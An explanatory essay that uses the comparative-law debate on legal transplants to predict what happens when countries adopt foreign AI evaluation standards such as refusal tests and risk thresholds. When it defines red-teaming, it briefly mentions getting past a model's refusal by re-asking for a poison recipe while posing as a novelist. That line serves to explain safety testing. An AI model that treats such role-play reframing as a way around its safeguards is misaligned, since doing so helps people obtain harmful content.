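# What the legal transplant debate predicts about exporting AI model evaluation standards

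## What is exported when an AI evaluation standard crosses a border?

An AI evaluation standard is a rule or agreed method for testing an AI model and judging the result. Developers in the United States and China build most of the highly capable general-purpose models, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), but the models pose risks worldwide. A government elsewhere that wants to test those models can write its own standard or adopt one that another government, a company or an international body has already written.

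States have borrowed one another's laws since antiquity, and since the 1970s scholars of comparative law have argued about whether a copied law works the same way in the country that adopts it. Their arguments and findings suggest what may happen when a country adopts AI tests developed elsewhere. Very little published work connects the two subjects, so most predictions about AI drawn from the comparison are inferences.

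### The tests

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model graduate-level science questions and count the right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, such as two hundred mathematics problems with an answer key, that evaluators can use to test many models. Even specialists use these terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes in a footnote that other people call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

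Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. For example, a tester might ask for a poison recipe, get refused, and ask again while posing as a novelist. Refusal testing is a simpler, related method that a computer can run. It counts how often a model refuses requests from a list.

A risk threshold is a stated level of compute, capability or expected harm at which a duty applies or a risk becomes unacceptable. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on stricter duties. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the term only for limits on estimated harm. They regard compute as an easily measured but crude first filter, capability as a better guide, and estimated harm as the right quantity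 in theory but still too unreliable to base decisions on.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and attach test results and a description of the model's filters.

### Borrowed law

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that moves from one legal system (the source) to another (the recipient). The Scottish legal scholar Alan Watson made transplants a major topic with his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*, and scholars have disputed ever since whether a rule can survive the move intact.

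*Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) traces the spread of the French civil code of 1804, a classic case of legal transplant. Napoleon's conquests took the code into the Netherlands and parts of Germany, and Poland put it into force in the original French. Louisiana followed its plan in 1808 without military compulsion. After Napoleon fell, the Dutch replaced the code with one that was essentially a translation of it. Recipients often left out the articles on marriage and divorce, or the rules on mortgages, which they thought technically defective.

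Some of the changes did not alter the text. In France, an article about damage done by things in a person's custody grew into a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without proof of fault), but in Italy and the Netherlands it did not. Lawyers outside France often kept closer to the letter of the code than the French did, so in this case the law changed in the country it came from rather than in the countries that borrowed it.

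Graziadei considers "transplant" a poor metaphor because law tends to spread gradually, and notes that others prefer "reception", "transfer" or "circulation of legal models". The metaphor also misleads because a transplanted organ leaves the donor, whereas a borrowed law stays in force at home. If the law later changes there, the recipient is left with a copy of an outdated version. This seems especially likely with AI tests, because their owners revise them often.

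### One pass mark in two countries

Suppose that a source country requires every chatbot on its market to refuse at least 95% of a list of 1,000 harmful requests, and a second country adopts the rule with the same list. The 95% threshold is unchanged, but three other things may have changed: what the test measures, what a given result obliges someone to do, and how much risk a decision-maker accepts. This three-part division is a working tool for this comparison, not an established taxonomy in either field.

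An exported test may no longer measure the same thing. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests concern distilling spirits at home, which is a crime in the source country and a lawful hobby in the recipient. A model that follows the recipient's law will help with those 100 and refuse the other 900, so it scores 90% and fails. A cruder model that also refuses any request mentioning alcohol passes. The score measured respect for the criminal law in the source country, but in the recipient it partly measures a tendency to refuse lawful requests. Evaluators would call this a loss of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

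If the recipient keeps the list in its original language, the score also gives little information about users who write in another one. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, says members of the international network have agreed that evaluators should test across languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

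The institutions around a test determine what its result obliges anyone to do. In the source country, a developer whose model scores 93% may have to keep it off the market until it improves. If the recipient has no authority that licenses chatbots, the same score may only be recorded in a ministry's annual report. A court in the recipient country might instead accept a pass as proof that the developer took due care, which would make a minimum requirement a defense against lawsuits. Weak consequences are more likely at present, because almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to act on its findings.

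The accepted risk is the easiest of the three to overlook. With a 95% pass mark, a model can pass while answering one harmful request in twenty. How much harm follows depends on how many people ask and what they can do with the answer. The source country's regulator may have chosen 95% because shops there must report purchases of dangerous chemicals, so a recipe alone is of little use. A recipient country without such controls takes on a larger risk if it adopts the same pass mark.

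Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe choosing an acceptable level as a set of normative trade-offs about how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Regulators in older industries have at least written their answers down. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A 95% threshold stated alone omits the equivalent reasoning, and officials who copy it adopt the source country's trade-offs, possibly without realising that anyone had to make them.

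Fixing one of these things can disrupt another. If the recipient replaces the 100 questions about distilling with questions about offences in its own criminal code, the test again measures what its regulator cares about. But a 95% score in one country is then no longer comparable to a 95% score in the other, and a developer who hoped to sell in both countries after a single test has to test again.

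The invented rule has a real counterpart in China. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, includes a reference method for testing refusals with two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the must-refuse bank and at most 5% of those in the must-answer bank. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank, so a model tested on 300 from each may wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15. The must-answer bank closes a loophole in the invented rule, under which a model that refused everything would score 100%.

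The content of both banks is specific to China. The must-refuse bank has to cover 17 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, pornography, and discrimination by age or occupation. The must-answer bank has to include questions on China's system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A model passes largely by distinguishing permitted from forbidden speech about China. Another country could keep the 95% and 5% thresholds and fill both banks from its own law, but it would then be borrowing only two numbers and a format. If it also kept the questions, it would be testing for offences against China's political order, and its copy would soon be out of date because the standard calls for updating the banks at least once a month.

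The consequences of a score also depend on local institutions. The standard supports the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft, describes registration as the most important enforcement tool of China's interim rules on generative AI, and providers must document their compliance to register. A country that imported the standard but had no registry could not use the results this way.

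Even the title is hard to translate, because the Chinese word *ānquán* covers both "safety" and "security". The drafters used "security" in their English title, while translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

### Routes of export

The most familiar route is for one jurisdiction to copy another's statute. Schwab and colleagues count some of the jurisdictions in their study as regional rule-makers whose neighbours copy them. They trace the regulatory concept of "general-purpose AI" to the EU's AI Act, which defines a "general-purpose AI model", in short, as a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

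A regulator can also copy from or refer to a text published by an international standards body instead of drafting its own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), for example, already publish general guidance on how businesses can set limits on risk.

Government testing institutes also agree on methods with each other and bring them back to their own countries. In July 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, a page that presents the international network's guidance to Australian readers.

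Procurement can bring a foreign evaluation standard into a country without any new law. If a health ministry will buy only chatbots that reach a certain score on a foreign benchmark, every bidder has to meet that standard.

Companies may also carry a standard abroad by applying one policy everywhere they sell. Schwab and colleagues report two opposed views on how often this will happen. Christoph (2026) argues that a firm can sell the same trained model in every market while giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) holds that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that the cost of customising models for each market makes the code a worldwide baseline for the firms that sign it. Both may be right about different requirements, since varying a model's training by country costs more than varying its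 documents. A requirement on refusal rates probably falls in between, because a company can add a filter in one market and leave it out in another.

These routes export different things. A statute brings a duty, at least on paper. A company's worldwide policy brings the company's own view of how much risk is acceptable, which officials in the recipient country may never have examined. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings neither. It covers how to choose and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results, so a country that adopts it imports a way of measuring and still has to decide what a bad score means.

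### The international network

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an AI safety institute or a similar office. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate them. Several have since changed their names. China is not a member, so its refusal standard has developed outside the network.

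The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members called themselves technical organisations and presented the launch as a continuation of a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul that May. Signing the Seoul statement did not guarantee membership. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Italy and Germany as signatories and potential members, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member at that stage.

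The network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes" and adds "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, the UK government attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. In the same release, the British AI minister described the network's mission as making trust the foundation of progress.

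The American account of the network has a different emphasis. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US standards agency NIST wrote that its AI centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". By then, Britain and the United States had agreed to the same list of good testing practices.

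## What do legal scholars disagree about when a law is borrowed?

Comparative lawyers disagree about whether sharing a text, as Britain and the United States now share a list of testing practices, makes two countries' law more alike. Some think it instead hides the differences between them or creates new ones.

### Borrowing without social fit

A long tradition in legal thought holds that a country's law mirrors its society, so a rule made for one people should rarely suit another. Watson's 1974 book rejected this idea. According to *The Debate on the Diffusion of Law* (2017), Watson studied how Roman law spread across Europe and concluded that borrowing had been the main source of legal development and that lawmakers had rarely invented anything in isolation.

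One of Watson's examples is a set of rules on married couples' property. The rules began with the Visigoths, became the law of the Iberian peninsula, moved from Spain to California, and spread from there to other western states. These societies had little in common, so the rules are unlikely to have survived because they fit each one closely.

Watson attributed legal borrowing to the legal profession. In a critical account of his theory, the legal theorist Gunther Teubner explains that lawyers have to argue from authority and precedent (*Legal Irritants*, 1998). They would therefore rather adopt a rule that a respected foreign system already uses than invent one.

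The history of Roman law fits this explanation well. Graziadei describes how scholars in Bologna revived it around 1070, when no ruler was enforcing it. The universities then trained administrators, judges and advocates who put it into practice across much of Europe. Roman law had much less influence in England, where centralised courts relied on lawyers who had mostly trained as practitioners. How a country trained its lawyers seems to have mattered more than how closely its society resembled ancient Rome.

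Watson thought that a borrowed law needs very little social fit. His critic Pierre Legrand, in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, quotes him on an attempt to unify English and Scottish contract law. The two teams of reformers found that they approached supposedly common ground with opposite habits of thought. Watson dismissed this problem as too academic, writing that practising lawyers and business people in the two countries notice only differences in the rules, often with irritation. He also believed that a single basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be relatively easy to draft.

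Most of this evidence comes from private law, which covers matters such as contracts and property. Teubner cites work by William Ewald on the American Revolution that roughly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law, which changed for political reasons. Rules that require companies to test AI models are mostly public law, so the comparison with AI depends mainly on the kind of law for which Watson's historical evidence is weakest.

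### Carburettors and kidneys

In his lecture *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), Otto Kahn-Freund considered when a government can safely copy a foreign law and argued that the main obstacle is politics. He placed legal rules on a scale between a carburettor, which only has to be fitted properly in its new car, and a kidney, which the new body may reject. International limits on a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor, and rules that distribute power are close to the kidney.

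Kahn-Freund's lecture updates Montesquieu's argument that one nation's laws would suit another only by a great coincidence, for reasons that included differences in climate, soil, religion, wealth, customs and form of government. Kahn-Freund argued that most of these differences had come to matter less among industrial countries, where people lived in similar flats and watched similar television, but that political differences had grown. A lawmaker should therefore ask how far a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that does not exist at home. This includes both the constitution and the influence of organised groups such as employers, trade unions and churches.

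Divorce law shows how culture and political power differ as obstacles to borrowing. By 1973 lawmakers in London, New York, Sydney, Stockholm and Tokyo had all accepted that divorce should release people from a failed marriage rather than punish a fault, even though family law is close to religion and custom and so should resist borrowing. Ireland's constitution still banned divorce. Kahn-Freund could explain the contrast with England only by the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

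A technical rule can also fail if the people who must apply it are powerful enough to refuse. Britain adopted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover cargo at sea, but rejected the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on cheques and other written orders to pay. British lawyers were proud of their own 1882 code. They also objected that the continental rules could protect an innocent buyer of a forged document, whereas English lawyers held that nothing could make a forgery valid.

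The lecture's main example is Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which copied much of its content from the United States. An American collective agreement was generally a formal written contract for a single plant. In Britain it was often a resolution of a permanent negotiating committee, surrounded by unwritten custom, so treating it as a contract made little sense. The Act also let a court decide which union an employer had to recognise. In the United States a regulatory commission made that decision, but Kahn-Freund thought it was a policy decision for which British ministers should answer to Parliament.

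He predicted in his lecture, when the Act was only two years old, that these provisions would fail. The Act's rules on unfair dismissal, a diluted version of German ones, looked more likely to last. Even there, British lawmakers left out the power to order an employer to take a worker back, because English courts traditionally refused to enforce employment contracts that way.

The International Labour Organization had already made the same distinction in its treaties. They protect the freedom to join a union in strict legal terms but require only "measures appropriate to national conditions" for collective bargaining.

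Some of the lecture's own examples count against its thesis. France and Germany tried the English jury in the nineteenth century and later abandoned it, as the theory predicts. But many continental countries successfully copied France's highest administrative court, and the form of local government that British occupiers introduced in north-western Germany after 1945 was still there in the 1970s. Kahn-Freund allowed that institutions that distribute power, as both of these do, can move in "favourable conditions", but he did not say how a lawmaker could recognise those conditions beforehand.

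### The same words, a different rule

When the British Parliament banned racial discrimination in the 1960s, it took the phrase "national origins" from American civil rights law. Kahn-Freund mentions a British court decision as a reminder that the phrase may mean something quite different in a country without America's long history of immigration. He treats such a change in meaning as an exception, while Legrand thinks it happens whenever a law is borrowed.

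He argues that a rule consists of its words and the meaning a community gives them. If another country copies the words, its lawyers and judges give them a different meaning. Since the meaning is part of the rule, he concludes that the second country has a different rule and nobody has transplanted anything. If the second country also has to translate the words, the words change too.

A borrowed law's meaning changes because its interpreters bring assumptions they cannot fully see. Legrand traces these assumptions partly to legal education and partly to upbringing. He writes that an English child is already a common-law lawyer in the making before thinking of law school. Which interpretation prevails also depends on who has power within the legal community, for example judges or professors.

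His best example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, an English case from 1982. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that people bringing public-law claims had to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. This required a sharp line between public and private law, which French lawyers had drawn long before. But England adopted the distinction without three things France had: judges with administrative expertise, a distinct idea of state administration, and courts that led their own inquiries. English lawyers debated at length which cases belonged on which side, and the distinction they ended up with differed from the French one.

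Legrand concludes that at best a meaningless string of words can cross a border. His own account of meaning doesn't support this, because he accepts that some of a rule's meaning is in the text before anyone interprets it, and that part can cross with the words. His evidence is also thin. He argues that a Roman rule on sales must have meant something different in sixth-century Constantinople, pre-revolutionary France and feudal Prussia, but admits that no one has yet demonstrated this. Teubner adds that Legrand's theory does not easily explain the many legal institutions that Western countries have borrowed from one another quickly and smoothly.

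### How much of the quarrel is about a word?

Watson replied in a talk in Maastricht in 2000, which he later revised and published. He said he had always believed that a borrowed rule changes in its new legal system and that nobody could expect it to operate in exactly the same way. He used "transplant" to mean the copying of rules, institutions, concepts and structures. Legrand would use the word only if the rule's meaning was transferred too, so the two were largely arguing about different things.

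Watson also complained that Legrand had misquoted him as describing a massive borrowing "of rules", when the original sentence referred to the borrowing and longevity of "rules and institutions". Even the arrangement of a textbook can be a transplant in Watson's sense. The structure of a second-century Roman introduction to law passed into Justinian's *Institutes* in the sixth century, and from there into modern civil codes.

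Legrand borrowed an example from Walter Benjamin, who wrote that the German word *Brot* and the French word *pain* mean different things to their speakers, though both translate as "bread". Watson answered that *pain* also means different things to a poor French villager and a rich Parisian. Similarly, a ban on cocaine means one thing to a small dealer and another to the dealer's neighbours or the police. If every difference in meaning created a new rule, a single town would have several laws against cocaine.

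The reply settles whether transplants exist. Both men accept that countries copy legal texts all the time and that the copies work differently from the originals. *Legal Transfers as Processes of Cultural Translation* (Foljanty 2015) similarly concludes that Legrand never doubted that lawmakers use foreign models, and that the real disagreement was about what law is.

But a practical disagreement remains. Watson thought that sharing a rule makes two legal systems much more similar, and that working from the same text may lead lawyers in both countries to think more alike. Legrand held that we can learn nothing about the original rule from the one in the borrowing country. Someone could test this by giving judges in both countries the same cases and comparing their decisions. Neither scholar offered that kind of evidence, because Watson argued from legal history and Legrand from a theory of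 interpretation. Statistical studies of borrowed law came later.

The reply did not end the dispute either. *Guile and the Guise*, a later article on comparative law, approvingly quotes Lawrence Friedman's view that Watson's premises "are ludicrous".

### Good faith comes to Britain

Teubner argued that a modern legal rule is closely linked to only some parts of society, such as politics, the economy, health or technology. He therefore thought both sides had posed a false choice between law that is independent of society and law that reflects all of it. A loosely linked rule moves to a new country fairly easily, though lawyers there will still reinterpret it. A closely linked rule meets more resistance, because a new law does not by itself change how an economy or a health system works.

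Gunther Teubner proposed the term "legal irritant" for a borrowed rule that sets off unforeseen changes in both itself and the recipient system. The recipient's lawyers rebuild the rule, and their own system changes as they do so. The transplant metaphor leaves out this outcome because it allows only for rejection or acceptance.

His example is good faith, roughly the duty to deal fairly and take the other party's legitimate interests into account. It is central to German contract law, but English and Scots law have no explicit general principle of this kind. *Good faith*, an essay comparing the three, suggests English and Scots law may have an implicit one. In a 1992 case, English judges called a duty of good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

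In 1994, Britain implemented a 1993 EU directive through regulations that made a term in a consumer contract unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it caused a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. British judges now had to apply a phrase that German courts and scholars had been interpreting for a century.

In Teubner's analysis, the first change comes from the way lawyers reason. German judges and professors had turned good faith into an elaborate system. Courts used it to add duties to a contract (such as a duty to share information), to stop people from abusing their rights, and to rewrite contracts after drastic changes in circumstances. Teubner expected English judges to avoid such a system and work from the facts of familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient. Common lawyers also tend to distrust broad clauses. *Good faith, the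 common law and the CISG*, an article on the convention for the international sale of goods, says they see such clauses as a threat to legal certainty.

The economy causes a larger change. German companies had long-term relationships with their banks, suppliers and employees, and business associations coordinated whole industries. People who rely on each other for years can also exploit each other, and the German duties of good faith helped control that risk. British companies faced short-term investors, strong competition and weak business associations, and their managers had more power over staff. Teubner thought these companies would meet German-style duties of cooperation with "cool indifference".

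The good faith clause could still matter in Britain if judges used it to stop powerful companies from abusing their position. This would differ from its purpose in Germany, where it supported cooperation between firms.

Suppose every seed merchant in a country uses the same standard contract, which limits what a farmer can claim for bad seed. Under German good-faith rules, it makes no difference whether one company or a trade association wrote the contract. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds*, a British case from 1983, the court treated the whole trade's use of such a clause as a reason against it. The case predates the 1994 regulations, but if British judges brought the same attitude to good faith, they might strike down a contract that German judges would uphold. Teubner expected such contradictory decisions in apparently equal cases, under a directive meant to make the law more uniform.

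Companies respond to the first judgments in their own way, for example by rewriting their contracts, and this brings new disputes to court. Law and business practice keep changing in response to each other until both stabilize.

Teubner's argument was also a forecast. He published it in January 1998, when the regulations were only a few years old, and presented parts of it as guesses based on his impressions of British contract law. In 2011, *Good Faith in English Law* still discussed whether English contract law had a principle of good faith at all. That is consistent with his theory, but equally consistent with English law simply rejecting the principle.

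The theory is also hard to refute because it allows for a borrowed rule to be ignored, be rejected, destroy an existing arrangement, or change along with it. Only one result is improbable under the theory, which is that a rule with close links to the economy does the same job in both countries. A critic should look for examples of that result.

### Predictions for AI tests

None of the four scholars was writing about AI evaluation, so everything in the table below is an inference from their arguments. A test's items, scoring rules and pass marks correspond to the words of a legal rule, and the judgments people make using the test correspond to the rule's meaning.

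Watson and Teubner disagree most clearly about what happens over time. If two countries adopt the same test, Watson's argument implies that their evaluators will come to judge models more alike, while Teubner's implies that their judgments will diverge, at least if the test is closely linked to each country's industry. Researchers could test this by giving evaluators in both countries the same set of chatbot answers every year and recording how often their verdicts agree.

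Kahn-Freund's and Legrand's arguments also conflict over tests that have no legal consequences. On Kahn-Freund's scale, a method for scoring answers should be close to the carburettor and work wherever someone installs it properly. Legrand's argument suggests that evaluators in different places would apply even this method differently. His argument is weakest for a mathematics benchmark that a computer marks against an answer key, because people have little to interpret until they decide what the score shows about the model.

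| Position | What spreads | What changes | Where failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Whole tests, copied almost unchanged. A country's tests resemble those of the institutions its evaluators respect, even where its own risks are different. | Little in the text and something in how people use it. Evaluators who share a test become more alike. | In the choice of model: a poor or outdated test spreads because prestigious bodies use it. |
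| Kahn-Freund | Scoring methods and reporting formats. Powers to delay or ban a model spread less often. | The consequences. A recipient keeps the test but replaces a ban with a duty to report. | Where a bad result would require a ministry, court or organised industry to give up power. |
| Legrand | Test items, pass marks and definitions, as text. | What evaluators count as "harmful" or "acceptable", so that the same answers get different verdicts. | In comparisons: governments treat two scores as equal when they reflect different judgments. |
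| Teubner | Shared wording, including open-ended duties such as keeping risk "acceptable". | Both the test and its surroundings. Companies, auditors and courts adjust to the test and then alter its use. | Some years later, as side effects nobody planned and growing differences between countries with the same text. |

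## When do borrowed laws take root, and how strong is the evidence?

In the 1990s economists began to compare legal systems statistically. Rafael La Porta and three colleagues sorted 49 countries into legal families by whether their laws descended from English, French, German or Scandinavian law. Written law in the English family gave shareholders and lenders the strongest rights, and some readers concluded that poor countries should copy English-style law.

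Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tested a different explanation on the same 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001; journal version 2003). They argue that how a country received its law matters more than which legal family the law came from.

### Forty-nine countries

They argue that citizens and businesses take cases to court when they understand what a law is for, and that these cases give judges and lawyers practice and a reason to improve. If the law makes little sense locally, people avoid it and nobody presses for better courts. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

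The authors sorted countries into three groups by how each first acquired a comprehensive formal legal system, which most did in the nineteenth century.

| Group | Rule for coding | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Developed its legal system mainly at home | 10 | England, France, Germany, United States |
| Receptive transplant | Adapted foreign law to local conditions, or had a population that already knew its basic principles | 11 | Japan and Argentina (adapted), Australia and Belgium (knew it), Italy and the Netherlands (both) |
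| Unreceptive transplant | Did neither | 28 | Colombia, Egypt, India, Singapore, Spain |

A country could count as having adapted a law without changing much of it, if its lawmakers made an informed choice. Japan worked through French-inspired drafts of its civil code before choosing a mainly German model that left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its lawmakers dropped a rule that required state approval for new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. They brought the rule back at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed theirs.

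"Legality" here means how well a country's legal institutions work in practice. The legality score combines five ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten: efficiency of the courts, rule of law, absence of corruption, low risk of expropriation and low risk of contract repudiation. Because the ratings rise and fall together, the score uses principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. The highest possible score is about 21.9, and the average country scored 16.05.

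They then used regression to estimate how legality varied with the manner of reception, the legal family and membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. After they removed the variables with no clear effect, this equation remained:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if in the French family) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

A country outside the OECD with English-family law would score about 16.7 as a receptive transplant and 13.7 otherwise. The three-point difference is 70% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely countries differ. French law lowers the score by 48% of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants did about as well as origins, so borrowing did no visible harm by itself, though a sample of only eleven such countries could easily miss a modest difference.

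The unreceptive countries had laws that were no worse on paper than those of the receptive countries. They even gave lenders slightly stronger rights on average, although that difference may be due to chance. But they lacked institutions that made the law work.

The manner of reception is linked to income only indirectly, through legality. In a second equation, each extra point of legality is associated with about 39% more national income per person. Once the authors controlled for legality, the manner of reception had no further association with income. Multiplying the two effects implies that an unreceptive transplant lowers income per person by about 63%. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994, and the authors calculate that a receptive transplant would have raised it to roughly $3,785. Copying English law in the same unreceptive way would have made no difference.

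### Weak points in the statistics

The legal scholar Antonina Bakardjieva Engelbrekt has criticised this kind of research at length. She mainly criticises La Porta's work, and finds the reinterpretation by Berkowitz and colleagues more convincing on many points. But the two studies share data and both code whole countries, so several of her objections to La Porta's work seem to apply to the reinterpretation too.

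Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, objects that giving a country's law a single label hides its layers. She cites later work by economists that traces Japan's commercial law to Germany but its bankruptcy code to England. Berkowitz and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their text lists Sri Lanka among the countries with French law, while their table gives English common law as its main source. They recoded some doubtful cases. When they counted Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, the penalty for unreceptive transplants grew from 3.0 points to 3.5.

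The labels also group together countries with very different histories. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive because British settlers brought English law with them. The indigenous peoples did not know that law, and the settlers took power from them by force. A government that wants to copy a foreign law can learn little from countries whose settlers already knew the law they brought.

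The three-point estimate also depends heavily on seven countries. At the start of 1994, only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey), and only three of the other 21 countries did not (Argentina, Chile and Israel). Without those seven, the unreceptive transplants would be exactly the countries outside the OECD, and no regression could separate the effect of unreceptiveness from that of OECD membership. Spain and Portugal are also among the countries whose coding the authors doubted.

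Reverse causation is another concern, because countries that were already rich or well governed in the nineteenth century may have found it easier to adapt foreign law, and may have stayed rich for other reasons. A country's income in 1994 cannot itself have changed how it received its law in the nineteenth century.

The claim that legality raises income is even more doubtful. The two have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, but rich countries can also afford better courts, and the people who rate legal systems may favor them. Influence also ran both ways in developing countries between 1995 and 2005, when stronger shareholder rights helped stock markets grow and demand from investors drove some of the legal changes.

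Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether OECD membership was just a marker of wealth. They reasoned that if it were, it should predict income even after allowing for legality. Membership did not predict income in their main data, but it did in a second set of ratings, for 1997 and 1998. So by their own test, the later results may partly reflect differences in wealth that existed for other reasons.

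But the second set of ratings supports their main claim. The penalty for being unreceptive to borrowed law rose to 87% of a standard deviation, while the penalty for French law fell to 35% and became statistically uncertain. This partly answers Bakardjieva Engelbrekt's complaint that such studies depend on second-hand scores with hidden biases, because the main result held with both sets of scores.

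It does not answer her point that a legal text reveals little about how people use it. The legality index rates a country's institutions in general and does not record whether anyone used a particular borrowed law.

She also criticises La Porta's theory as static, because it does not explain well how law changes. Berkowitz and colleagues likewise code each country once and compare the result with ratings from about a century later. South Korea counts as unreceptive because Japan imposed its codes there under colonial rule, and nothing Korean lawmakers did after 1945 can change that label. Some borrowing also takes a long time. McGinty (2022), in *Long Legal Transplants*, describes twenty years of Japanese reform to the rules on directors' pay as a single transplant.

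### A clause that waited almost forty years

Japan counts as receptive because of the codes it adopted between 1868 and 1899. But classifying the whole country as receptive cannot explain why a rule it imported in 1950 went almost unused for decades.

The duty of loyalty forbids company directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's. For example, a director who learns that the company needs a piece of land may not secretly buy it and sell it to the company at a profit. American courts developed the duty over many years. Japan wrote it into its Commercial Code during the American occupation, as part of a wider reform of company law.

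*Re-examining Legal Transplants* (2003), by Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt, reports that for almost forty years after Japan adopted the duty of loyalty, its courts never applied it separately from the older duty of care, which requires directors to manage a company competently. In 1970 Japan's Supreme Court treated the new clause as merely clarifying the old duty. Courts began to apply the duty of loyalty separately only in the late 1980s.

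Kanda and Milhaupt explain the delay with two conditions, fit and motivation. The first kind of fit, "micro-fit", is how well a rule complements the recipient's existing law. Japan already had the duty of care and specific rules on deals between directors and their companies, so judges had little need for a broad new principle. The second kind, "macro-fit", is how well the rule complements the recipient's economy and politics. In post-war Japan, banks and business partners held large blocks of shares and monitored managers, while shareholders rarely sued.

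A country's motivation for borrowing a law may be that people there expect to use it, or that a foreign power wants it. Japan adopted the duty of loyalty under occupation, when no strong group of Japanese lawyers or investors was waiting to use it.

The clause failed even though loyalty was a familiar idea in Japan. *Japanese, East Asian, and Transnational Fiduciary Orders*, a study of the law on people who manage others' affairs, describes how East Asian countries absorbed Western rules into their own traditional notions of loyalty. Japanese directors and judges could understand the principle and still have no use for the clause.

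The late revival suggests that fit mattered more than the original motive, since the reason for adopting the clause in 1950 could not change afterwards but the conditions around it did. As ties between companies and their banks loosened, other kinds of supervision became more important. In 1993 Japan also cut the fee for shareholder lawsuits brought on a company's behalf to a flat 8,200 yen, and many more shareholders sued. Kanda later studied how legal rules on directors' duties in large Japanese companies interact with their enforcement.

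One case cannot settle the matter, because fit and motivation were both poor in 1950. But it shows that ten or even thirty years may be too soon to judge a borrowed rule.

Japanese company law also offers a rare test of what happens when two countries start from the same text. *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law* (West, 2001) compares Japan's 1950 code with an American model statute of the same year. Both drew on a 1933 Illinois law, but West found that they grew apart over fifty years. Lawmakers in each country were free to amend their version, so the result provides little evidence about whether judges in two countries would read an unchanged text the same way.

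### Motives and harm

Jonathan Miller, an American scholar of Argentine law, examined motives more closely in *A Typology of Legal Transplants* (2003). He distinguishes four kinds of borrowing, which often overlap:

- A cost-saving transplant spares lawmakers the work of drafting a rule themselves.
- An externally dictated transplant satisfies a foreign government, lender or trading partner.
- An entrepreneurial transplant has local champions who invested in learning the foreign model and gain from its adoption.
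- A legitimacy-generating transplant borrows the prestige of its source, as Argentina did when it modelled its 1853 constitution on that of the United States.

Each kind of transplant in the typology might fail in a different way. Support for a dictated law may vanish when the foreign pressure ends, and support for a law adopted for prestige may weaken when its source loses standing. A law copied to save effort may have no defenders. Local champions will probably keep working for an entrepreneurial transplant, but they may shape it to suit themselves. Miller drew mainly on Argentine history, so these are plausible expectations rather than measured effects.

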